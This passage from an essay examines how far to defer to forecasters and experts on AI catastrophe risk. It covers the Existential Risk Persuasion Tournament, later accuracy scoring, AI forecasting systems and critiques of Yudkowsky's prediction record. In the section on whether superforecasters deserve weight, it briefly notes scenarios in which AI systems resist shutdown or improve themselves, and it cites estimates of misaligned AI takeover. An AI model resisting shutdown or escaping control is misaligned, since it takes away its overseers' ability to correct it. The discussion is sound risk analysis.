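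Averaging Shah's figures doesn't settle what to fund, either, because the answer depends on which option is used as the unit. Suppose the health organisation is worth 1,000 times as much as other alignment work to Yudkowsky and a tenth as much to Shah, and Yudkowsky gets 30% of the weight. If other alignment work counts as 1 unit, the health organisation averages about 300, which favours funding it. If the health organisation counts as 1 unit, other alignment work is worth 0.001 to Yudkowsky and 10 to Shah, which averages about 7 and favours funding that work instead. To choose, the reader would need both people's estimates in a shared unit, such as percentage points of risk removed.

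Shah then restated Ngo's proposal in a form that both accepted as roughly right. The reader picks a panel of advisers, gives each a weight, and divides money and time among their recommendations in proportion to those weights. Shah agreed that most of his calculations no longer applied, but said the weights still mattered a lot, since cutting an adviser's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the reader's resources. Ngo expected bargaining to soften the effect, because advisers would give up influence over things they hardly care about. Shah replied that they all want money and time, and that bargaining can stop them from undermining each other but can't increase the total. Ngo said that extra money wouldn't change much in alignment, where people didn't know how to use it. Shah answered that the weights also determine which ideas newcomers hear first and what a community asks politicians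 for.

Shah has the stronger argument on this last point, at least for resources that people can divide. Ngo's method makes a reader less dependent on an adviser's exact probabilities, but the reader still needs a way to set the weights. Ngo put the chance that Yudkowsky's worldview is right at 15 or 20%, up from 10% before he reflected on it. Under Shah's rule, people would then put up to twice as much money and time into Yudkowsky's recommendations.

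### Merging worldviews piece by piece

Another commenter thought Ngo was going in entirely the wrong direction. The commenter argued that most worldviews are local models, which contain a few constraints on how the world works and imply little about anything else. In most areas only one model makes a strong prediction, so a reader can use that one. Where two models conflict, the reader should look at why each has worked elsewhere and ask which of those reasons still applies. In the commenter's view, Ngo's parliament discards the information needed for that comparison because it uses only each worldview's recommendations.

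Ngo agreed that it is better to examine the details when people can. But he was interested in broader worldviews, which conflict even when they lack detail. An environmentalist may know little economics and a free-marketeer little ecology, yet each is confident that the details will prove them right. Similarly, Yudkowsky may make no strong prediction about any single part of the alignment problem and still insist that no combination of the parts solves it, while Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks some combination does. A reader who tries to combine these claims quickly reaches a contradiction, but the actions the two researchers would recommend may be almost entirely compatible.

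The commenter replied that the honest response to such a contradiction is to admit that one of the models must fail here and that we don't yet know which. They said averaging the two would only hide the problem. Ngo accepted this, since he had been arguing against averaging himself, and by the end neither was sure how much they disagreed.

A reader with ten hours could probably examine the reasoning behind only one disputed step. For the others, they can first check whether the dispute affects their decision. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends this because people often don't need an opinion on a difficult question to answer a practical one. In the grant example, a funder who learned that testing ranked highly under both worldviews could have chosen it without deciding how an AI catastrophe would begin.

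## Does forecasting skill carry over to AI and its long-run risks?

When a disputed step affects the decision, a reader who defers to forecasters on it needs to know whether people who forecast ordinary events well also forecast AI well. The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. Some of its questions about the near future now have answers, so researchers can compare participants' risk estimates with how accurately they forecast AI.

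### The tournament and its estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is a researcher, recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. (A summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute reverses the two numbers, but its table includes AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.) From June to October 2022, the participants worked through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good reasons.

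The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions that run past 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the other experts' and superforecasters' forecasts and score better the closer they get. The table shows each group's median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of all people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

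| AI causes | 88 superforecasters | About 30 AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed much less about what to do. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent such disasters, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on prevention. So a donor deciding how to give another $10,000 could have deferred to either group and put the largest share towards preventing AI disasters.

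Much of the gap in the estimates also has little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the economy just as deeply. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. On these figures, a superforecaster who became certain that such systems were coming would still end up at half of what the experts had said without that assumption. Mistakes about the speed of AI progress can therefore explain only part of the disagreement. (Only 78 superforecasters and just over 20 experts answered, and the survey didn't define extinction.)

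The experts weren't a random sample of people who know about AI. About 42% of them had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suspected that experts who spend months arguing with strangers about existential risks are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to give high estimates.

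A later panel suggests that the choice of experts matters. The institute launched *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) with 339 people from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. In mid-2026 its median expert gave an AI catastrophe of the same size a 5% chance by 2100, less than half the 12% that experts gave in 2022. Some of the drop could be due to experts changing their minds, although AI progress had been faster than most people expected. For smaller disasters, superforecasters gave a higher estimate than experts, the reverse of the usual order. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%.

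Good forecasters don't all agree with the tournament's superforecasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) points out that Samotsvety, Sempere's own forecasting group, expects much more technological change from AI than the forecasters the institute picked. Thirteen of Samotsvety's members had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover needn't mean extinction, but it is hard to see how the same evidence about skill could support both that estimate and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

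A question's wording may affect estimates this small. The institute also surveyed the public, and people who gave their answer as odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less suggestible, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had checked this at that point.

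### Thirty-eight answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

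| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups did equally well. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Climate technology shows how experts could do better on AI without doing better overall. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines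 would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Some of their lead on AI may therefore come from a general optimism about technology that happened to match progress in AI but not in hydrogen.

The weighting formula favors the experts by about 65 to 1 when applied to only the four AI outcomes with λ at 1, but it favors neither group when all 38 questions count equally. Using only the AI outcomes looks better for a question about AI, but 65 to 1 is far too strong because all four outcomes largely reflect one surprise, how quickly language models improved. Someone who saw that coming would have done well on all four.

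Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Participants did far better than educated members of the public. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

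Sempere had warned about records of this kind two years earlier. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a terrible pandemic each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is right, but after ten years there is an 82% chance that no pandemic has happened and a rival who always said 0% has the better score. Anyone choosing an adviser at that point would probably choose the rival, whose forecasts give no warning of a pandemic. Over a short period without a catastrophe, forecasters who expect none score best, and there has been no AI catastrophe so far.

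The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks, and none were statistically significant. This is the most important result for deference, because it means that giving more weight to the accurate participants would hardly change the average estimate.

Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, so skill and risk estimates could still be related. Suppose their true correlation is 0.4, but only a quarter of the variation in people's scores comes from skill and the rest from luck. The measured correlation would then be 0.4 × √0.25, or 0.2, which is easy to miss in a group of this size. A strong correlation would probably still have been visible.

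### Guessing what other people will say

In 2023, before any scores were available, the tournament's results seemed to support the lower estimates. Hadshar reports that the participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, were less worried than the rest. The median superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth and 0.38% among all superforecasters. For experts, the medians were 0.24% among the top fifth and 3% overall. There is also some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are good at predicting short-run events. If that skill extends to the far future, the lower estimates deserve more trust.

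However, the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters also did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a small community whose members had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply have known what their friends would say.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another reason for the pattern. The participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and expects others to say 10%, when most say 1%, gets a poor reciprocal score even if 30% is correct. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict the prevailing opinion, which is useful only if that opinion is roughly right. Karger and colleagues also found that the same participants were extreme in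 their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. They see this as a sign that people look for confirmation when any embarrassing feedback is far off. It also means that short-range scores were unlikely to distinguish worried participants from unworried ones.

The 2025 scoring further weakens the case for the lower risk estimates. If better judgement leads to lower estimates, the people who were most accurate about real events should have been less worried than the others, but they weren't.

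### More recent scorecards

Forecasters had misjudged AI before. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* compares forecasts about AI with others on the Metaculus site. On a logarithmic scale where zero means no better than spreading one's bets evenly, the AI forecasts averaged 0.70, while forecasts of quantities on all subjects averaged 2.17. The AI questions may have been harder, but a community with a good general record kept only part of its advantage on them. Its forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of publications.

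A group that follows AI closely did better in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, scored the forecasts that 421 people gave in a survey by the AI Digest. Most had some experience of working on or studying AI, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, was 40%, and the best AI system reached 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. They overestimated progress on one coding benchmark by 7 percentage points and underestimated it on a cybersecurity benchmark by 20.

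Their forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. So although people who worry about AI overestimated public concern about technology, they weren't simply prone to exaggerate AI's growth or risks.

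This is some support for trusting specialists, but no group of superforecasters answered the same questions, and a year is a short period. People in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, and if anything slightly less so. Epoch AI explains that this can happen because people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about what they mean.

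Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers the following months and compares more groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the institute's panel expected, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

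Todd chose the questions and is one of the forecasters being assessed, though the assessment is not flattering. Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high, and most forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or GDP. Todd explains the underestimates by saying that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether it would stay fast. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, which is normally a sensible compromise, but the faster trend continued.

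Knowledge of the field did little to help people foresee the biggest surprise. In a survey at the end of 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. The panel's experts made a similar but smaller error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, their median forecast for a difficult programming benchmark was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the panel's survey closed.

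Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel which level of historical importance AI will reach, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers from the first and eighth surveys. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". In the first survey, 38% of experts already thought that level the most likely, and by the eighth, 53% did.

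Errors in forecasting AI progress matter for risk because forecasters give higher risk estimates when they assume faster progress. In the panel's mid-2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* found a similar pattern for human-caused epidemics. Its median expert put the annual chance of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

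A reader can use this to defer selectively. Someone who trusts the panel's judgement about what rapid progress would bring, but thinks the panel keeps underestimating progress, should be nearer to its 10% than to its overall 5%. They would be overruling the experts on the pace of progress, where the record is poor, while still relying on them for the consequences. That may well be right, but it isn't deference to a track record, because no one has a record of predicting those consequences.

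### Whether superforecasters deserve any weight on AI risk

Some critics argue that superforecasters' views on AI risk should barely change a reader's own. They give four grounds for deferring to someone and argue that none applies to superforecasters.

One reason to defer to people on a subject is that they have a visibly good record on it, since people with sensible views on their own field can have wild views on others. Superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the critics doubt that they would have done better on practical effects such as revenue. Another reason to defer is that people belong to a group strongly selected for being right about the subject. People defer to mathematicians because mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and those who keep making mistakes don't last. Superforecasters, by contrast, mostly earned the title on geopolitical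 questions.

A person may also deserve deference if their arguments keep holding up when the listener checks them. The critics say the superforecasters they have met are reasonable people who know little about AI and rely on the rarity of extinctions caused by technology. They think this is the wrong comparison, because a superintelligent system would be more like a new and cleverer species than a new tool. The last possible reason for deference is that the person is honest and much more intelligent than the listener. The critics don't think that forecasting tournaments or perfect scores on a college entrance exam select for intelligence strongly enough to justify deference for this reason.

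A former Metaculus employee often asked professional forecasters about AI risk and found that they had almost no awareness of the case for it and little interest. Someone else answered that the forecasters might know the arguments and reject them. The tournament offers some support for that answer. Hadshar's summary of what the teams wrote includes the possibility that AI systems would resist being shut down or improve themselves. It also includes the objections that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Seventeen superforecasters have also published reviews of a long report on AI risk, so readers can judge their reasoning directly.

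The benchmark forecasts were bad, but the best reply to the critics is that they are limited evidence of how well superforecasters judge the risk of AI catastrophe. That risk depends on regulation, on how quickly companies adopt AI, and on technical progress, and no one has a track record covering all of these. If weak selection and poor feedback are reasons to discount superforecasters, they are also reasons to discount AI specialists and the critics themselves. On this view, readers should start with the superforecasters' estimates and move towards those of specialists who have been more accurate. Someone still has to work out how far to move, since being right about benchmarks doesn't show that the rest of a specialist's outlook is right.

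A rough calculation can treat the worried outlook as two claims: that AI progress will be fast, and that very powerful AI would probably escape human control. If a reader gives each claim a 30% chance and generously counts the tournament's four AI outcomes as 65 to 1 evidence for fast progress, the probability of fast progress rises from 30% to about 97%.

If the reader treats fast progress and loss of control as independent, the probability of losing control stays at 30%. Suppose instead that the reader thinks control would fail with a probability of 50% if progress is fast and about 21% if it is slow, which also averages 30%. Then the evidence raises the probability to 49%. Further successes on benchmarks could not take it past 50%, because that is the reader's estimate even if fast progress is certain. To argue for a higher figure, the critics would have to give reasons why fast progress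 makes loss of control likely.

The reply also accused the critics of circular reasoning, since they use their own opinion of AI to decide that superforecasters reason badly about it. The critics answered that anyone who judges an adviser by the adviser's arguments has to do this. That seems right, but it means this reason for discounting superforecasters can't help a reader who has no view of the arguments yet. The record on AI progress is stronger evidence for such a reader, and it supports giving superforecasters some weight, but less than their fame suggests.

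Specialists with good records face the same problem when the subject changes. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who foresaw AI's technical progress did so largely by expecting straight lines on graphs to continue. Politics, the economy and culture now have more influence on how AI turns out, and Nardo thinks the same people have been much worse at forecasting those. If so, the superforecasters' experience may soon be more relevant than the specialists'.

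### AI systems as forecasters

Readers in 2026 can also consult AI forecasting systems. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that such a system is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The program supplies prompts and search tools, and may assign parts of the question to several copies of the model. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning.

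The best AI systems score about as well as superforecasters overall on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no AI system had done before.

Metaculus compares bots and people on the same questions, and reports that its early 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question, which could be chance. A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. It is fair to call the two groups roughly level in the spring, though *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that the professionals had won every such comparison up to that time.

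Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, disputes how much ForecastBench can show. Its *Not So Fast* argues that some of the benchmark's market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, need only a sports database. It adds that a system can score well by copying the market, and one OpenAI model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells its own forecasts, but *The Copier Line* reports a related result. Of 527 entries on ForecastBench, 437 did significantly worse than the market price they had been given, so they would have improved by repeating it. A system can match superforecasters and still do worse than the market price it was given, and for AI catastrophe there is no reliable market price to copy.

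By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems equalled or beat the best humans on standard questions, and asked how far this skill extends to other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which are about how likely one thing is if another happens, apparently because the systems didn't fully grasp the idea. Experts expect gradual improvement, but Alexander reports that they still placed the systems below top superforecasters.

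Causal questions are harder to test. If the economy tends to be bad after one party wins an election, the party may have caused that, or voters may have chosen it because the economy was already bad. A forecaster can be right about the conditional question and know nothing about the cause. One approach is to include the earlier state of the economy and many other circumstances in the forecast, then see whether the winning party still changes it. But nobody can rerun an election to check the answer. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. Most questions governments have about AI risk are causal, because governments want to know whether a restriction would reduce the danger, not just whether the two are correlated.

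Alexander's list also includes AI progress, where AI forecasters share the superforecasters' weakness. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one within months. So many errors in the same direction are hard to explain by luck, though some experts doubt that they show a real problem, since even good forecasters must sometimes be wrong about surprising events.

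The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a regularly updated set of forecasts that uses the median answer of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in which at least 10% of people die was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' individual answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The human experts on the institute's panel had given 2% by 2050.

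The models' figures are surprisingly close to those of the tournament's AI experts in 2022, who said 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The models may have reached similar figures by evaluating the evidence, or they may be repeating what worried people have written, since their training data probably includes many published estimates. If they are repeating those estimates, they add nothing to them, like Goldman's second expert, who agrees with the first whether or not the first is right. Their ForecastBench results don't show which explanation is right, because the benchmark's questions have answers against which copied forecasts can be checked, and this question doesn't.

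### What 2030 could add

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the odds shift by 9 to 1 in the experts' favour. If he doesn't, they shift towards the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, so the result can count heavily only against the superforecasters. Other questions, on spending on computer research, the share of people in work or looking for it, and the size of the software industry, would test whether the experts' lead extends from benchmarks to the economy.

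If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be almost no evidence about whether experts or superforecasters judge the risk better. Experts gave such a catastrophe a probability of 0.35% and superforecasters gave it 0.01%, so its absence would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9999/0.9965, or 1.003 to 1. It would not vindicate sceptics, because the experts also predicted it with more than 99% confidence.

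The institute will be able to check whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, and whether those accurate over eight have different views of the risks by 2100. These findings would be more useful than any about AI itself. If accuracy doesn't last from 2024 to 2030, there will be little reason to expect it to last to the end of the century. If it does last, and the accurate forecasters lean clearly towards high or low estimates, readers will for the first time have a reason based on measured accuracy to prefer one group's estimate, though they will still have to extend an eight-year result to a forecast made 78 years ahead.

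## What can be inferred from one person's past predictions?

The tournament results are averages over dozens of people, but many newcomers get their idea of AI risk from one person, often Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2022 he began to say in public that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that the most people could hope for was to "die with dignity". Garfinkel acknowledges in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about the subject than anyone else. That seems like a good reason to give his view extra weight. Two forum posts from that year examined his past predictions and found no further reason to do so.

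### Four conditions for a record

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Jotto999, starts with a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever shares fall. Jotto999 sets four conditions that would expose this pundit. Forecasters must register their predictions in advance, make them clear enough that people agree afterwards whether the event happened, give probabilities so that others can check calibration, and make enough predictions to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

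Jotto999 thought Yudkowsky was claiming the prestige of a forecasting track record without having one. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for moving their estimates about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had foreseen six years earlier. He had also written that later events favored him over Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about AI, and that his early belief in the importance of AGI had held up better than what early effective altruists were saying. Jotto999 considered these claims opinions formed after the fact. Someone who can see where a Metaculus forecast is heading can enter a forecast and let the site score it.

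Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming dates because he considered it a harmful habit of mind, worried about other people's mental health, and feared that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 answered that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as Tetlock found, and that nobody can tell whether an intuition is good without testing it. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders had argued that short-run questions can't reveal long-run judgement. Jotto999 accepted that people who are calibrated over three years may still be guessing over thirty, but thought they had a much better chance at that range than people who aren't calibrated even over three.

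Jotto999 does give Yudkowsky credit for betting, since he had made one bet with the economist Bryan Caplan and agreed to another with Paul Christiano. Finding something to bet on with Christiano was hard. Yudkowsky explained that both of them would predict the near future by extending straight lines, because in his story business goes on as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, while in Christiano's story smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky then shouldn't say five years later that the world had turned out the way he said. They did find some small differences. Christiano would have been surprised if romantic chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion, while Yudkowsky guessed that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves everywhere.

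Christiano also noted that his own view of AGI rested on beliefs that imply predictions about the next few years, such as where AI profits will come from. If Yudkowsky's view implied no such predictions, short-run scores could count for or against only Christiano's. A view that can't be tested early may still be right, but the person who holds it can't appeal to a track record to support it.

### Garfinkel's examples

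Garfinkel's June 2022 post used informal predictions, most of which would fail Jotto999's conditions. The oldest comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999. He expected nanotechnology (machines that can build things atom by atom) "no later than 2010". He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that people would almost certainly misuse it. Garfinkel understands that this was a large part of the case for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute at first planned to build a superintelligent AI itself, because it saw no other way to control nanotechnology in time.

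In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team would manage this between 2005 and 2020, and probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also announced a programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. (Gwern Branwen, a writer who followed the project at the time and otherwise defends Yudkowsky, found the premise ludicrous and was glad that almost no work went into it.)

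The next example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson. His typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with a modest computer finds some deep new insights and writes an AI that can rewrite itself and soon takes over the world. When Hanson asked about the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said this sounded right only for the last stage, once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel thinks the prediction would be extreme even at ten orders of magnitude, and finds the reasons for it weak. One reason was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepts that about ten million lines of code may therefore be enough for a human-level system, but training it might still take enormous computing power.

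Two more examples concern arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, when Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had important gaps. Later he relied on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Several researchers have since criticised these arguments. Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have taken any of these mistakes into account.

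Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked", said that a fuller survey would surely make a better impression, and gave about a 50% chance of eventually wanting to correct something in the post. Garfinkel accordingly concluded only that Yudkowsky's record is at best fairly mixed, that he tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence, and that people shouldn't defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on AI risk. Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and personally estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

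After a long discussion, Garfinkel conceded that even this conclusion needed more support. His post mentions that Yudkowsky has thought about the problem longest and developed many of the original arguments, but Garfinkel never weighed these reasons to trust him against the bad predictions. Garfinkel might also have dropped the coherence example, because commenters had offered a kinder reading of what Yudkowsky meant. Garfinkel still stood by the claim that the record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

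### A young man's predictions

Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished revising the nanotechnology essay, and may have been 17 when he wrote the first version. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person who happens to share his name. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared Garfinkel's use of the essay to digging up someone's high-school homework on communism. Habryka also pointed out that the 2001 forecast was presented as only a guess. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued that only the date was wrong, because widespread nanotechnology would be extremely dangerous.

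Garfinkel rejected the comparison with homework because very few people of that age decide for themselves that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, help found an organisation to prevent it, and spend years working on it. The prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today.

One commenter argued that the age of Yudkowsky's predictions, more than twenty years, is a good reason to discount them, but that his disowning them after they failed is not, since anyone can do that. Habryka replied that people who visibly learn from a mistake are less likely to repeat it. In terms of the relevance factor λ, the failed prediction stays on the record but should count for less if the forecaster has changed the method that produced it.

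Whether Yudkowsky has done so is hard to establish. Bensinger cited a 20,000-word series of essays in which Yudkowsky examines his early errors, but Garfinkel had read them as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to see the danger from AI, not why he had expected new technologies so soon. Habryka then found a dialogue in which Yudkowsky discusses "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 predicted superhuman AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky blames the period, when almost nobody he knew attached probabilities to such forecasts and he hadn't yet learned about cognitive biases. This is a fairly clear admission, but he also says there that he should have used a probability distribution, and he has since declined to publish one for AGI.

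As Habryka says, critics can't reasonably demand that Yudkowsky admit error in the later examples. Yudkowsky still believes in a sudden takeoff and in his arguments for AI risk, so someone who thinks he is wrong has to argue against those views.

### Two meanings of "track record"

When Yudkowsky listed his successes, Jotto999 said that only something like a series of Metaculus forecasts counts as a track record. Jotto999 later shared Garfinkel's post approvingly, although its list of Yudkowsky's failures came no closer to meeting that requirement, and Bensinger objected to the double standard. Bensinger preferred the ordinary meaning of "track record", in which Linus Pauling's record includes both his great discoveries in chemistry and his bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, even though he never gave probability distributions for either.

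Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel hadn't produced a forecasting record, but thought that when someone keeps claiming to anticipate events well, critics may point to their vague predictions that look wrong. Otherwise no one could question a pundit who avoids making predictions that can be scored. This is fair as long as vague predictions that look right count too. Yudkowsky has almost no record, good or bad, of predictions that can be scored, and whether his vaguer ones count as successes or failures depends on how a reader with hindsight interprets old prose.

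They also disagreed about how much evidence a strict record would provide. Bensinger guessed that a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks would supply between 1% and 10% of the evidence for judging someone's thinking about AGI. He would raise that figure if somebody predicted AI progress very well for years, because he and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone can. A commenter who liked Jotto999's post thought it had singled out Yudkowsky unfairly, since few people who discuss AI risk have scored records, though such records are still more common among them than in most communities.

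### The debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for several years about whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. That question is still open, but they also disagreed about many things that have since become clearer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post, goes through these disagreements one at a time, considering which man's followers would have been more surprised by later events. To limit cherry-picking, it uses a single text, the 700-page collection of the debate and related writing from 2008 to 2013.

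| Disagreement | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Whom events favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts | Worthless as a route to AI | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or copies of human brains run on computers | AI | Brain copies, by a little | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Whether AI systems can easily share what they learn | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Whether improving one AI project helps the others | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
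| What drives progress | Better algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |
| Whether AI needs what humans already know | Not with the right design | Yes | Unclear |
| How many insights are missing | About ten, or fewer | A great many small ones | Depends on the reading |

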